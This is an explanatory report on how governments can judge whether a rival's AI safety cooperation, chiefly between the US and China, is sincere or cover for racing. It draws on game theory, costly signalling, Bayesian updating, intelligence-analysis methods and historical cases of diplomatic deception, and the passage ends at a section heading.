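# How to tell whether a rival's AI safety cooperation builds trust or covers a race

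## The two readings of a rival's AI safety cooperation

Governments that compete in AI also talk to each other about its dangers, such as models that escape their operators' control or help someone build a weapon. The talks can cover how to test a model before release, how to warn the other side of an accident and, most ambitiously, what neither side will build. The United States and China are the main example. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, two years after the last official one, as Xiao (2026) recounts in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. In September they added an incident channel, a direct line for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

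An outsider can read a rival's AI safety talks in two ways. The rival may want the talks to end in limits that bind both sides, or it may want the benefits of talking while its laboratories press on. A government that mistakes a sincere rival for a cheat keeps up a race that neither side wanted. If it makes the opposite mistake, it slows down alone.

### What separates the two readings

AI safety cooperation is trust-building when the state offering it is sincere, meaning that it would accept restraint if its rival did too. An insincere state would not accept restraint, and uses cooperation as cover to gain time, information or reputation, or to slow its rival. Restraint here means a limit on what a state builds or releases, such as a cap on the computing power used for a single model. Accepting restraint means complying with the limit as well as agreeing to it.

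Both definitions depend on what a state would do with an offer that its rival may never have made. Nobody can look that up, and the outcome of past talks is a poor substitute. In *Words of War*, a study of two centuries of wartime diplomacy, the political scientist Eric Min defines sincerity by intentions rather than results. His example is the Russo-Polish War, in which two rounds of talks ended without a treaty but only the second was insincere. In July 1919 delegates from the two sides met, failed to agree, and arranged to meet again in secret under the guise of Red Cross prisoner exchanges. Thirteen months later the two sides met in Minsk, just as a battle for Warsaw began. Each wanted to see who would win the battle, so each raised preconditions that it expected the other to reject.

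Min counts talks as sincere if the parties want an agreement, which is a little too generous for AI. A state may very much want an agreement, but only if it binds just the other side or is easy to evade. By the definitions above, such a state is using cooperation as cover. Refusals need the same care, because a state that turns down a limit when it cannot tell whether its rival would comply might still accept a limit it could check.

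### Why racing does not settle the matter

A sincere state may keep buying chips and training larger models until restraint is mutual, even while its diplomats discuss safety, so this obvious evidence against a rival does not prove it insincere. A small game shows why. Each state either restrains itself or races, and illustrative numbers rank the outcomes for each state from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

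| | Rival restrains itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere state restrains itself | 4 | 1 |
| Sincere state races | 3 | 2 |
| Insincere state restrains itself | 3 | 1 |
| Insincere state races | 4 | 2 |

Let *p* be the state's estimate of the probability that its rival will hold back. For the sincere state, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so it holds back only when *p* is above 1/2. For the insincere state, restraint is worth 1 + 2*p* and racing 2 + 2*p*, so it races whatever it believes. When *p* is below 1/2, both states race, and an observer who sees only the racing cannot tell them apart. The more a sincere state fears being left behind, the more confident it must be in its rival's restraint before it holds back, and the more it behaves like an insincere state. If it rates being left behind at −5 instead of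 1, for example, it holds back only when *p* is above 7/8.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, made the general argument in 1978. He used two games with the same structure as the table: the stag hunt (the sincere state's preferences) and the Prisoner's Dilemma (the insincere state's). As Snyder's 2000 profile *Robert Jervis* explains, he showed how states that want only to keep what they have can end up in an arms race, because whatever one does to make itself safer makes the others less safe. Jervis called this the security dilemma and thought it much milder where defence is easier than attack and where others can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Neither condition obviously holds for a general-purpose AI model.

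The insincere state in the table still prefers mutual restraint (3) to mutual racing (2). If inspection were strict enough to rule out cheating, only those two outcomes would remain, and such a state might keep a bargain it would otherwise break. Inspection would not restrain a state that prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint.

### States that fit neither reading

Some states have no fixed answer to an offer of mutual restraint. Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), sorts the intentions of adversaries into expansionist, opportunistic and status quo. An opportunistic state would like the distribution of power to shift its way and may have plans ready in case the chance comes, but it does not pursue the shift while it expects to lose a lot by trying. In AI, such a government would hedge. It would fund both safety research and larger training runs, and it might accept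 a limit in a year when its laboratories lag but refuse the same limit after a breakthrough. Min also allows for such changes. He treats sincere and insincere negotiation as ideal types, calls the choice between them "neither binary nor permanent", and attaches sincerity to a particular round of talks instead of to the people conducting it. A judgement about a hedging state therefore needs to specify the date and the terms of the limit.

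A divided government is a different problem because it lacks the single intention that the definitions depend on. The foreign ministry may want a treaty while the defence ministry wants the lead, so the diplomats can be honest and the state can still fail to restrain itself. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, also points out that private companies lead much of the innovation in AI, and that their incentives may differ from those of the state where they are headquartered. A rival dealing with a divided government needs to know who would have to carry out the restraint, and whether the officials who favour it could make them do so.

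Hedging and division look much alike from outside. Trump agreed to the incident channel at the September meeting, and he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. A president could take both positions because he was keeping both options open, because his officials had gone further than he liked, or because he wanted the channel purely for show.

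### What cover can buy

Fred Iklé and Paul Pillar, two earlier writers on diplomacy, used the term "side effects" for consequences of talks that have nothing to do with reaching agreement. Min calls a negotiation insincere when a party is mainly seeking these effects. In AI, the party would likely be seeking time, information, a better reputation or a slower rival. These aims are worth distinguishing because each would leave different evidence.

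*Diplomatic Negotiation* summarises Iklé's 1964 argument that a state can negotiate to gain time to prepare for war, or to hold the other side back until that side no longer finds war attractive. An AI rival would use the time to build its next model, or the data centres for it, before anyone had agreed a limit. Stalling shows in how a party conducts the talks. American labour law obliges employers and unions to bargain in good faith, and Min lists the conduct it forbids: failing to meet at reasonable intervals, bargaining piecemeal, withholding relevant information, creating impasses over irrelevant topics, and not signing completed agreements. No such law binds states, but the list describes stalling quite well.

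Governments reveal information in any serious exchange about safety. One that explains how it tests models for dangerous abilities, for example, also reveals something about which abilities it has found. A state that joined to collect this information would probably ask more questions than it answered, and would ask more about how its rival's models work than about how they fail.

A government that negotiates for the sake of its reputation is trying to impress third countries and its own public. New Paradigms Forum's *International Negotiations* observes that negotiations can show the public that a government wants a peaceful solution, whether or not it expects one. Min's example is Israel in late 1948. Its delegation at the United Nations helped draft a Security Council resolution that called on all sides to return to earlier lines and arrange a peace, although Israel was gaining ground.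 The delegation expected the Arab states to reject the text and take the blame. They did, and Israel continued its advance in the Negev with fewer objections from abroad. The sign of this motive is a proposal written for the other side to refuse, usually with a lot of publicity.

A state can slow its rival by proposing limits that restrict the rival more than itself. A country short of advanced chips might call for a cap on computing power, and a country whose firms already follow a certain testing standard might call for every country to adopt it. Either proposal could also be good safety policy. Evidence of the proposer's motive lies in what each side would give up and whether the proposer would accept a version that restricted it as much as its rival.

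Both sides can be insincere at once, and the intended audience for their cooperation may be someone other than the rival. In the 1970s, several NATO governments wanted to cut their forces. Washington feared it would have to fill the gap, so it proposed that the alliance negotiate reductions with the Warsaw Pact instead. According to Min, the United States and the Soviet Union both encouraged the talks while intending to let them stall, and the NATO states largely kept up their military spending.

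### Cheap talk, costly signals and indices

The observer needs an indicator, which is anything visible from outside that is more likely under one reading than under the other. Words seldom qualify because they are often cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by making a statement or going back on it. Every used-car seller, for example, says that the car runs well, whether or not it does.

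Now suppose a seller can offer to pay for all repairs in the coming year, and buyers will pay $500 more for a car with this warranty. A sound car needs $100 of repairs in a year and a bad one needs $1,500, so the owner of the sound car would gain $400 by making the offer, while the owner of the bad car would lose $1,000. Only sound cars come with a warranty, so the warranty separates the honest sellers from the others. If buyers would pay $2,000 more instead, both owners would profit from the offer and make it. The sellers would then pool, and buyers could not use the warranty to tell sound cars from bad ones.

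The warranty is a costly signal, an act or pledge that burdens the sender, now or later, and so may reveal what the sender wants. On CSET's definition, the sender suffers a political, reputational or monetary loss if it backs down. Yarhi-Milo counts an action as costly if it uses up substantial resources that the state cannot recover, or if it severely constrains the state's later decisions. An action without such a burden could come equally from a state with benign or malign plans. The warranty also shows that a heavy burden is not enough, because it must weigh more on the dishonest sender than on the honest one.

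The central result of Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The states in the table above differ in this way. By holding back, the sincere state risks one point (if the rival races) to gain one point (if the rival holds back too), while the insincere state loses a point either way. The insincere state would still hold back for a while if the gesture gained it something worth more than a point, such as a better reputation or a rival that relaxed. The more an insincere state can gain from such cover, the fewer signals distinguish it from a sincere one.

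Much of the official language about the US-China dialogue could come from either a sincere state or an insincere one. On 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would go on competing in AI and must work together to reduce its risks. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing takes nearly the same position, that competition does not preclude cooperation and that the two governments should manage risks separately from their contest over capabilities. A sincere state that races while it waits for mutual restraint would say this, and so would an insincere state, because the position excuses its racing in advance.

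Jervis had drawn a related distinction between signals and indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is something an actor sends for others to interpret, and it can be sent "on the cheap". An index is evidence of the actor's likely behaviour that is too costly, or too much a part of what the actor is, to fake. Snyder equates the pair with what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals. The match is loose, because a costly signal still has an intended audience and an index need not have one. How a government divides its computing power between safety work and new models might be an index, so long as nobody arranges the division for foreign observers to see. Jervis knew that actors do manipulate indices, and he studied this along with signalling.

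An index also depends on the observer's theory. In Yarhi-Milo's example, someone who believes that troubled governments start wars to distract their citizens will take domestic unrest in a rival state as an index of aggression, while a person who doubts the theory will see very little in it.

### Suspicion in both capitals

In August 2026, Dong Ting, an associate professor at CISS, set out Washington's doubts about Beijing and Beijing's doubts about Washington in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026). Dong starts from Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic opened in April to selected institutions and only later, with more guardrails, to the public. Anthropic presented this as responsible stewardship. Dong objects that American institutions wrote most of the standards for calling the model dangerous, that outsiders can hardly see who judged it safe for release,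 and that access depended more on geopolitical camps than on safety records. On this view, terms such as "responsible scaling" and "frontier threshold" also serve as industrial policy that shields certain firms, controls access to markets and makes export controls look respectable. In this report's terms, Dong suspects the United States of using cooperation as cover for slowing a rival.

Selective access is weak evidence for that charge, because a company that sincerely feared misuse of a model able to write attack code would also begin with a few trusted users, mostly in friendly countries. Dong partly concedes this, accepting that the risks are real but complaining that when the same words describe a danger and justify shutting out a competitor, the two purposes become hard to tell apart.

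Dong also describes the view from Washington, where an open safety pledge without outside verification "offers scant reassurance, however sincere it may be". Each side's stance hardens the other's. China-US Focus carries a similar account from 2026, in which Americans see Chinese AI as a systemic challenge and Chinese observers believe American talk of security hides an intent to contain China. It adds that the opacity and speed of AI make intentions difficult to verify.

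Yarhi-Milo expects decision-makers who already distrust an adversary to explain away even its costly gestures as deception or as a by-product of its economic interests. In the table's terms, this distrust keeps *p* low. If two sincere governments each think the other is less than 50% likely to show restraint, both will race, and each will then see the other's racing as a reason not to change its estimate.

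## How much a single indicator should change the assessment

An observer who already distrusts a rival can find a bad motive behind almost anything it does. One protection is to decide how much an action should count before interpreting it. The observer guesses how likely a sincere state would be to take that action and how likely an insincere state would be, then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how much the action should change the estimated probability that the rival is sincere.

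### From a starting estimate to a new one

The procedure has five steps.

1. Write down the hypotheses, with the date and the terms of the limit. One might be that in November 2026 this government would accept a cap on training runs above a stated size if its rival did, and the other that it would not.
2. Set a starting probability that the state is sincere, leaving out any evidence that will come up again in step 3.
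3. For each observation, estimate how likely it is if the state is sincere and how likely it is if the state is insincere.
4. Divide the first figure by the second to get the likelihood ratio, and multiply the odds by it.
5. Change the guesses, within reason, and see whether the conclusion survives.

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 40% chance of sincerity means odds of 40 to 60, or 2/3. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

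*P*(S | E) / *P*(I | E) = [*P*(S) / *P*(I)] × [*P*(E | S) / *P*(E | I)]

S means the state is sincere, I means it is insincere, E is the observation, and the vertical bar means "given". The first bracket is the starting odds, and the second is the likelihood ratio. A ratio above 1 favours sincerity, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose an observer thinks a rival is 40% likely to be sincere, and that 30% of sincere states in the rival's position would let foreign inspectors into their data centres, compared with 5% of insincere ones. (These figures, like those in the other worked examples, are illustrative.) If the rival accepts inspection, the likelihood ratio is 30/5, or 6, which raises the odds of sincerity from 2/3 to 4, a probability of 80%. If it refuses, the ratio is 70/95, or about 0.74, and the odds fall to 0.49, a probability of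 about 33%.

Accepting an inspection doubles the estimated probability that the rival is sincere, while refusing one lowers it by only seven percentage points. In this example most sincere states also refuse, perhaps to protect military secrets, so the observer should have expected a refusal with roughly the same confidence whether or not the rival was sincere. An official who treats a refused inspection as proof of bad faith is assuming, probably without noticing, that nearly every sincere state would have agreed.

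When a request is easy to grant, refusal should change the assessment more than agreement. Suppose that 90% of sincere states and 60% of insincere ones would send experts to a workshop on AI safety. If the initial probability that a rival is sincere is 40%, attending raises it to 50%, but staying away lowers it to 14%.

The average of the possible updated estimates, weighted by the chance of each result, must also equal the starting estimate. In the inspection example, the observer should expect acceptance 15% of the time, which would raise the estimate from 40% to 80%, and refusal 85% of the time, which would lower it to 33%. The weighted average is 40%. Someone who would grow more suspicious after either answer is therefore making a mistake, and it seems to be a common one. Aina and Schneider (2025), in *Weighting Competing Models*, ran experiments in which more than one process could have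 produced the data that participants saw. The most common response was to give full weight to whichever explanation fitted the data best, and biases of this sort often left people more certain of a conclusion whatever data they saw. A suspicious official does much the same thing by explaining acceptance as a show for visitors and refusal as concealment.

Step 5 matters because the percentages are guesses. Nobody has records of enough past inspection offers to calculate them, so the table shows a range of values.

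| Starting probability | Sincere states that accept | Insincere states that accept | Probability after acceptance | Probability after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 5% | 80% | 33% |
| 20% | 30% | 5% | 60% | 16% |
| 40% | 30% | 15% | 57% | 35% |
| 40% | 60% | 5% | 89% | 22% |

If a rival accepts inspection, the estimated chance that it is sincere depends heavily on the smallest number in the table, the share of insincere states that would accept. Raising that share from 5% to 15% lowers the estimate from 80% to 57%, even though people might describe a 5% chance and a 15% chance alike as "unlikely". It often helps to work out what share would change the conclusion. Here, if more than 20% of insincere states would accept, even a rival that accepts inspection is more likely to be insincere than sincere.

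Even guesses this rough are worth writing down because they show where people disagree. Two officials who start at 20% and 40% but agree on a likelihood ratio of 6 for the inspection will end up at 60% and 80%. They can stop arguing about the inspection, since their disagreement comes from what they believed before it.

### When several observations are really one

Multiplying the ratios together is safe only if the observations are independent, meaning that if an observer already knew whether the state was sincere, seeing one observation would not change the chance of seeing the next.

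Suppose a president returns from a summit and praises AI safety in a speech. The foreign ministry publishes a readout in the same words, and the ambassador writes a newspaper article on the same theme. Suppose also that 60% of sincere governments and 40% of insincere ones would decide to talk like this after a summit, a ratio of 1.5. An observer who starts with a 40% estimate that the government is sincere and counts the decision once moves to 50%. An observer who starts at the same estimate but counts all three statements multiplies the odds by 1.5 three times and reaches 69%. But once the president had decided what to say, the ministry and the ambassador would have repeated it whether or not the government was sincere. Their statements therefore have a ratio of 1, and the second observer's estimate is 19 points too high.

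To avoid this, an analyst can estimate how likely each new item is, given the earlier ones, first if the state is sincere and then if it is insincere, and use the ratio of the two. A legislature that funds joint testing after the summit may be partly following the president's lead, but it could have refused. The ratio for its vote would usually be above 1, though smaller than if the president had said nothing.

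Sources can depend on each other in the same way. If four newspapers report that a rival has paused a training run and all four spoke to the same official, the observer has only one independent report.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Intelligence agencies have a better-known procedure for weighing explanations against each other, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Heuer sets it out in a chapter of *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles he wrote for CIA colleagues between 1978 and 1986. He complained that analysts tend to pick the explanation they favour, look for evidence that supports it and stop when they find some, without noticing that most of that evidence would also support other explanations.

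ACH has eight steps. The analyst lists every reasonable hypothesis, preferably with colleagues who think differently, and then the evidence, including expected events that did not happen. The analyst then draws a matrix with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side, works along each row marking whether that item is consistent with each hypothesis, and deletes the rows that do not help to choose between hypotheses. The leading hypothesis is the one with the least evidence against it, regardless of how much evidence supports it. The last three steps are to check whether the conclusion would change if the key items were wrong, to report how likely each hypothesis is, and to list future events that would change the judgement.

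Heuer calls evidence diagnostic if it affects the relative likelihood of the hypotheses. A high temperature is a sign that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. In his worked example, analysts assess whether Iraq will retaliate for the 1993 American bombing of its intelligence headquarters. Saddam Hussein's public statement on the question is consistent with every hypothesis, because he might promise one thing and do another. Such a statement has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it can be ignored. Most official assurances that a country will compete in AI and also cooperate on its risks could be ignored for the same reason.

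The method is rougher than Bayes' rule in other ways. An analyst would probably mark the refused inspection, with its ratio of 0.74, as consistent with both sincerity and insincerity, and delete it. Deleting one refusal makes little difference, but five independent refusals of that strength would lower the estimate from 40% to 13%. The method also counts only the evidence against each hypothesis and ignores the evidence for it, and the matrix has no place for a starting probability. Heuer suggests fixing part of this by replacing the plus or minus in each cell with the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Dividing one cell by its neighbour then gives the likelihood ratio.

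Agencies adopted ACH long before there was much evidence that it worked. In a January 2000 paper, Robert Folker, an American Air Force sergeant, compared it with less formal approaches and found that it had a significant advantage, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2006). Later experiments have been much less favourable. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases about a criminal suspect, with vague evidence from informants of varying reliability. Some used ACH software and the rest chose their own approach. The ACH users were no better at giving probabilities that added up to 100%, treating similar cases alike, or reaching the answer that Bayes' rule implied from their own reading of the evidence. Both groups changed their minds too little, and the ACH users also gave weight to evidence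 that favoured neither hypothesis.

That experiment measured consistency because its cases had no correct answer. In an earlier experiment that did have correct answers, fifty British intelligence analysts judged which of four tribes a detainee belonged to, given the size of each tribe and twelve facts about him. Karvetski and Mandel report that the analysts who used ACH gave less coherent probabilities than those who did not, and were marginally less accurate. The ACH users' probabilities for the four tribes added up to an average of 177%, against 154% in the other group, though a gap of that size could be chance in so small a sample. Dhami et al. (2019) examined how the same analysts had worked and found that the ACH users were also less likely to take account of the tribes' sizes, which gave the starting probabilities.

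The ACH users in the British trial were far better at telling which of the twelve facts were useful, but their final probabilities were no more accurate. Simple arithmetic improved accuracy more. Replacing each analyst's four probabilities with the closest set that added up to 100% cut the average error by about a third, and then averaging all fifty analysts' answers brought the total reduction to 61%.

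In another experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, people using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) tended to rate two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as if they were independent, and making the duplication more obvious strengthened the tendency. Analysts who give each summit statement its own row in an ACH matrix risk making the same error.

These experiments used short, artificial tasks that people did alone. An intelligence office may spend months on a question, and a matrix might still help colleagues see exactly where they disagree. Heuer claimed this benefit, but the experiments did not test it. For judging a rival's sincerity, it is sensible to keep the matrix, write two probabilities in every row, and average the estimates of several people who have worked separately. Brief training in Bayesian reasoning also seems worthwhile. In one study, it raised the share of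 analysts who consistently chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable from 53% to 83%.

### Indicators that a rival can stage

All of this assumes the rival is not trying to influence the estimate. A government that knows what signs observers look for can produce them or hide them, as India hid its preparations for its 1998 nuclear tests.

In December 1995, American analysts saw preparations for a nuclear test in satellite images of the Pokhran site in Rajasthan (Clark 2021, *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test*). The American ambassador, Frank Wisner, demanded that India stop. When Indian officials asked why he thought they were planning a test, he showed them an image of the vehicles and equipment. India suspended the preparations, but it now knew which signs the analysts looked for.

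When India's new government decided to test in 1998, crews worked at night and returned the heavy equipment to its usual parking places by dawn. They hid the shafts under netting and the cables under sand and plants. Scientists travelled in small groups under false names and wore military fatigues at the site so that they looked like maintenance staff from above. Officials publicly assured Washington that no test was coming. By Clark's account, India also made a minor missile test at a range on the other side of the country look like a major one. American satellites reportedly turned to watch it, although the admiral who reviewed the failure for the CIA doubted that report. The tests on 11 May surprised the American government.

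The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* also cites reporting that the United States may have helped India hide its preparations. But it and Clark both cite articles by the same two *New York Times* reporters, dated the same day, so their agreement adds little. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, provides better confirmation. Its collection includes the State Department's telegram of 10 December 1995 arranging the meeting, and its account identifies the official who saw the photograph as A. N. Varma, the prime minister's principal secretary.

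American intelligence had reported no indication of a test in the near term. Heuer responded that anyone tempted to write "there is no evidence" should ask whether evidence would be visible if the hypothesis were true. He believed that ACH would have put a concealed test on the list of hypotheses. That is easy to say in hindsight, but his question is useful and can be put in numbers. Suppose that an insincere state could hide a forbidden training run 90% of the time, and that a sincere state has none to hide. Finding nothing is then only 100/90, or about 1.1, times as likely if the state is sincere, which raises the estimated probability of sincerity from 40% to 43%.

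Staging weakens an indicator by making insincere states more likely to show it. In the inspection example, insincere states might learn how much weight observers put on acceptance and build model laboratories for foreign visitors. If 20% of these states then accept inspection instead of 5%, the ratio falls from 6 to 1.5. The estimated chance that a rival who accepts is sincere falls from 80% to 50%, even though the observer sees the same thing as before.

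Indicators that a rival can stage are weaker evidence together than they appear, because one decision to deceive can produce all of them. Suppose a public list has three indicators, each shown by 60% of sincere states and 20% of insincere ones. Each indicator is then three times as likely from a sincere state, so an observer who assumes they are independent takes all three to be 27 times as likely (3 × 3 × 3). If a rival shows all three, that observer raises the estimate that it is sincere from 40% to 95%. But suppose the same 20% of insincere states stage the whole list and the rest stage nothing. Then 20% of insincere states show all three indicators, compared with only 21.6% of sincere ones (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), which aren't trying to complete the list and often miss an item. The correct ratio is 1.08, which raises the estimate only to 42%. In this extreme case, showing exactly two indicators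 would be better evidence of sincerity than showing all three, because no insincere state shows exactly two.

The main safeguard is to rely on indicators that are hard to fake. A government can prepare a laboratory for a visit in a few weeks, but to stage a year in which its largest data centre trains no new model, it would have to give up that year of training. Heuer suggests marking each row of the matrix for how easily someone could fake or hide the evidence and how much reason they would have to do so. Using different kinds of sources also helps. Clark thinks the deception at Pokhran worked partly because the Americans apparently relied mostly on satellite images, and that after 1995 they should have treated those images as a possible means of deception.

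Clark also advises analysts to look for evidence of the opposite whenever a government promises to do or not do something. This is sensible, but the promise itself is evidence against the rival only if insincere states make such promises more often than sincere ones. Otherwise, an analyst who counts the promise against the rival is again growing more suspicious whatever the rival does.

An observer can also keep some indicators unpublished, preferably by-products of a rival's ordinary work, such as the skills its safety institute hires for or the equipment its laboratories order. A rival that does well on the published indicators and badly on the unpublished ones is probably staging its cooperation. Publishing part of the list can still make sense, because a sincere rival needs to know what would reassure the observer. Suppose publication raised acceptance of inspection from 30% to 60% among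 sincere states and from 5% to 20% among insincere ones. Sincere states would then be 3 times as likely as insincere ones to accept, down from 6 times, but twice as many sincere states would accept.

An official cannot use a private indicator to persuade a parliament or an ally, and confronting the rival with it may make it useless afterwards, as happened with Wisner's photograph. An observer can also easily invent a private indicator after the event to justify a conclusion already reached. The observer can prevent this by recording each indicator, its date and its two probabilities before any result comes in.

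## Commitments that would cost an insincere state more

A rival will fake an indicator only if the result is worth what it gives up. A state that makes a commitment can gain credibility, meaning the other side's belief that it is sincere. The commitment therefore separates sincere states from insincere ones when credibility is worth more to a sincere state than what it gives up, but less to an insincere state than what it would give up. If credibility isn't worth the sacrifice to sincere states, they won't make the commitment, and if it is worth the sacrifice to insincere states, they will make it too.

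Suppose a government offers to leave its largest AI data centre idle for some months. Each idle month costs a sincere state $2 billion and an insincere state $4 billion, because the insincere state had meant to use that time to pull ahead. If the offer convinces the rival, the sincere state gets a mutual limit that it values at $20 billion, so it would accept up to ten idle months. How many months would deter an insincere state from making the same offer depends on what it could gain from a trusting rival.

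| Insincere state's gain from credibility | Halt that would deter it | Longest halt a sincere state would accept | Can a halt separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 billion | More than 2 months | 10 months | Yes |
| $30 billion | More than 7.5 months | 10 months | Yes, but only a long one |
| $60 billion | More than 15 months | 10 months | No |

If credibility is worth $30 billion to an insincere state and a six-month halt costs it $24 billion, the halt doesn't prove good faith, because the state still gains $6 billion by pretending. If credibility is worth $60 billion to it, any halt long enough to deter it is too long for a sincere state to accept. The halt costs an insincere state twice as much as a sincere one, so it can distinguish the two only if credibility is worth less than twice as much to the insincere state. Credibility is worth $20 billion to the sincere state here, so the limit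 is $40 billion.

A government can partly control how much an insincere rival gains from making a commitment. If it answers a six-month halt with a six-month halt of its own, the rival gains much less than if it cancels its next data centre. A modest reward makes the commitment more informative because an insincere state has less reason to make it.

### Four kinds of cost

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for a leader to make a message costly. Leaders can tie their hands by creating a penalty they will suffer only if they don't follow through. The usual penalty is an audience cost, such as voters' anger at a leader who breaks a public promise. Leaders can also sink costs by paying at once for something like a troop mobilisation. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this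 creates a greater risk of war. A safety pledge could carry a similar risk if a government had staked its reputation on a limit and kept to it after its rival started to cheat.

Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, associates tying hands with commitment and sinking costs with signalling. The difference matters for AI because a commitment changes what a state will want to do later, while a sunk cost can only reveal what it already wants.

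A state can pay for a signal now or later, and the amount may or may not depend on what it does next, which makes four possibilities. Fearon's list covers two of them. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020), Kai Quek of the University of Hong Kong adds the other two, installment costs and reducible costs. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. A government that builds bomb shelters to make a threat of war credible pays a reducible cost, because the shelters will reduce its losses if it fights.

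CSET applied all four to AI in 2023.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Effect of its later conduct | CSET's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | None | Licensing and registration rules for algorithms, large testing facilities |
| Installment | Later | None | Continuing verification, accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Tied hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | Policy statements, votes in international bodies, public promises to test models |
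| Reducible | Now | It can recover some or all of the cost | More interpretable models, work on investment standards, alternative designs |

Most of these commitments would not separate a sincere state from an insincere one. A testing facility is expensive, but a government bent on winning the race also wants to know whether its models work. It would also want interpretable models, whose inner workings people can examine, because they are easier to debug and control. It would recover its investment however it used the models. Helping to write standards requires little of a state, and it gives an insincere one a chance to write them in its own favour.

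How much a policy statement or vote reveals about a state's sincerity depends on whether anyone would punish a breach. An American president who breaks a promise to Beijing may lose few voters at home, and might gain some if the breach looks tough. Chinese leaders face no competitive elections, but they too can be embarrassed abroad. A statement by either government is more informative if it sets a numerical target and a deadline, and names the official responsible for meeting them.

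Licensing could help distinguish sincere states from insincere ones, depending on what the licence requires. Registering an algorithm only means filling in forms. An insincere state would find it much harder to accept a rule that lets a regulator refuse a licence to the country's most capable model, because it needs that model to get ahead.

Chip accounting looks like the best of CSET's examples. A sincere state pays for the meters and inspectors and accepts some risk to its secrets. An insincere state bears the same burdens and also loses the chance to train a large model in secret. CSET classes the accounting as an installment cost, but the burden differs between the two states because of what the records would reveal.

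A commitment can also burden a state without showing whether the state is sincere. CSET notes that American promises to build AI around human rights and civil liberties may strain relations with partners who do not share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy. The United States would face these problems whether it wanted mutual limits or a permanent lead, so China can learn little from them about American restraint.

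### Steps large enough to deter pretenders and small enough to risk

In Andrew Kydd's model of reassurance, states that distrust each other too much to risk the main bargain play a smaller round first. That round must matter enough that an insincere state would rather cheat immediately than wait for the larger prize, but not so much that a sincere state can't risk being wrong about its rival. Mikhail Gorbachev's unilateral troop cuts are often suggested as an example.

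*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out the model using the payoffs from the earlier table of sincere and insincere states, minus two points in every cell. For a sincere state, mutual restraint is worth 2, racing against a restrained rival 1, mutual racing 0, and restraint against a racing rival −1. For an insincere state, mutual restraint is worth 1 and racing against a restrained rival 2, while the other values stay the same. The states play two rounds, and first-round payoffs are multiplied by a weight, α. Each state's initial estimate of the probability that the other is sincere is *t*.

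Now suppose that states trust anyone who holds back in the first round and race against anyone who does not. A sincere state compares these two totals:

- Hold back: *t*(2α + 2) − (1 − *t*)α
- Race: *t*α

An insincere state compares pretending in the first round with racing at once:

- Pretend: *t*(α + 2) − (1 − *t*)α
- Race: 2*t*α

The sincere state holds back if α is no more than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*), for any *t* below one half. The insincere state races at once if α is at least 2*t*. Their first-round choices therefore differ when α is between these limits, which are 0.4 and 0.67 when *t* is 20%.

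| First-round weight (α) | Sincere: hold back | Sincere: race | Insincere: pretend | Insincere: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.32 |

A step of 0.3 is too small, because an insincere state does better by pretending to be sincere. A step of 0.8 is too large, and even a sincere state races. At 0.5, each kind of state does best by revealing whether it is sincere.

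Some first step always works, however low the starting trust, because sincere and insincere states lose equally when a rival exploits them, but only insincere states give up a gain by holding back. Kydd took this as an answer to offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about each other. In practice, though, the range of steps that work narrows as trust falls. When the starting trust, *t*, is 40%, any first step worth between 0.8 and 4 times the main issue will work. When *t* is 10%, the step must be worth between 0.2 and 0.25 times as much. Governments that cannot agree on what a training cap is worth are unlikely to find a step within so narrow a range.

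Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory, with players whose payoffs made them benign or hostile. Steps of intermediate size worked best, as Kydd predicted. But the effect was much smaller than predicted, and pairs of benign players still often ended up competing. Low starting trust also reduced cooperation, although in theory a smaller first step should have made up for it.

For the United States and China, a first step might be to exchange test results on one dangerous ability, followed by joint testing before release and only later a cap on training. The exchange would help each side judge the other's sincerity if a cheat had to give up a useful advantage to take part honestly. If both sides can take part honestly and race as before, the step is too small. If governments come to think that advanced AI will let one country dominate the other, any acceptable first step will look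 small by comparison, and an insincere state will lose little by pretending to cooperate.

### When AI promises a decisive advantage

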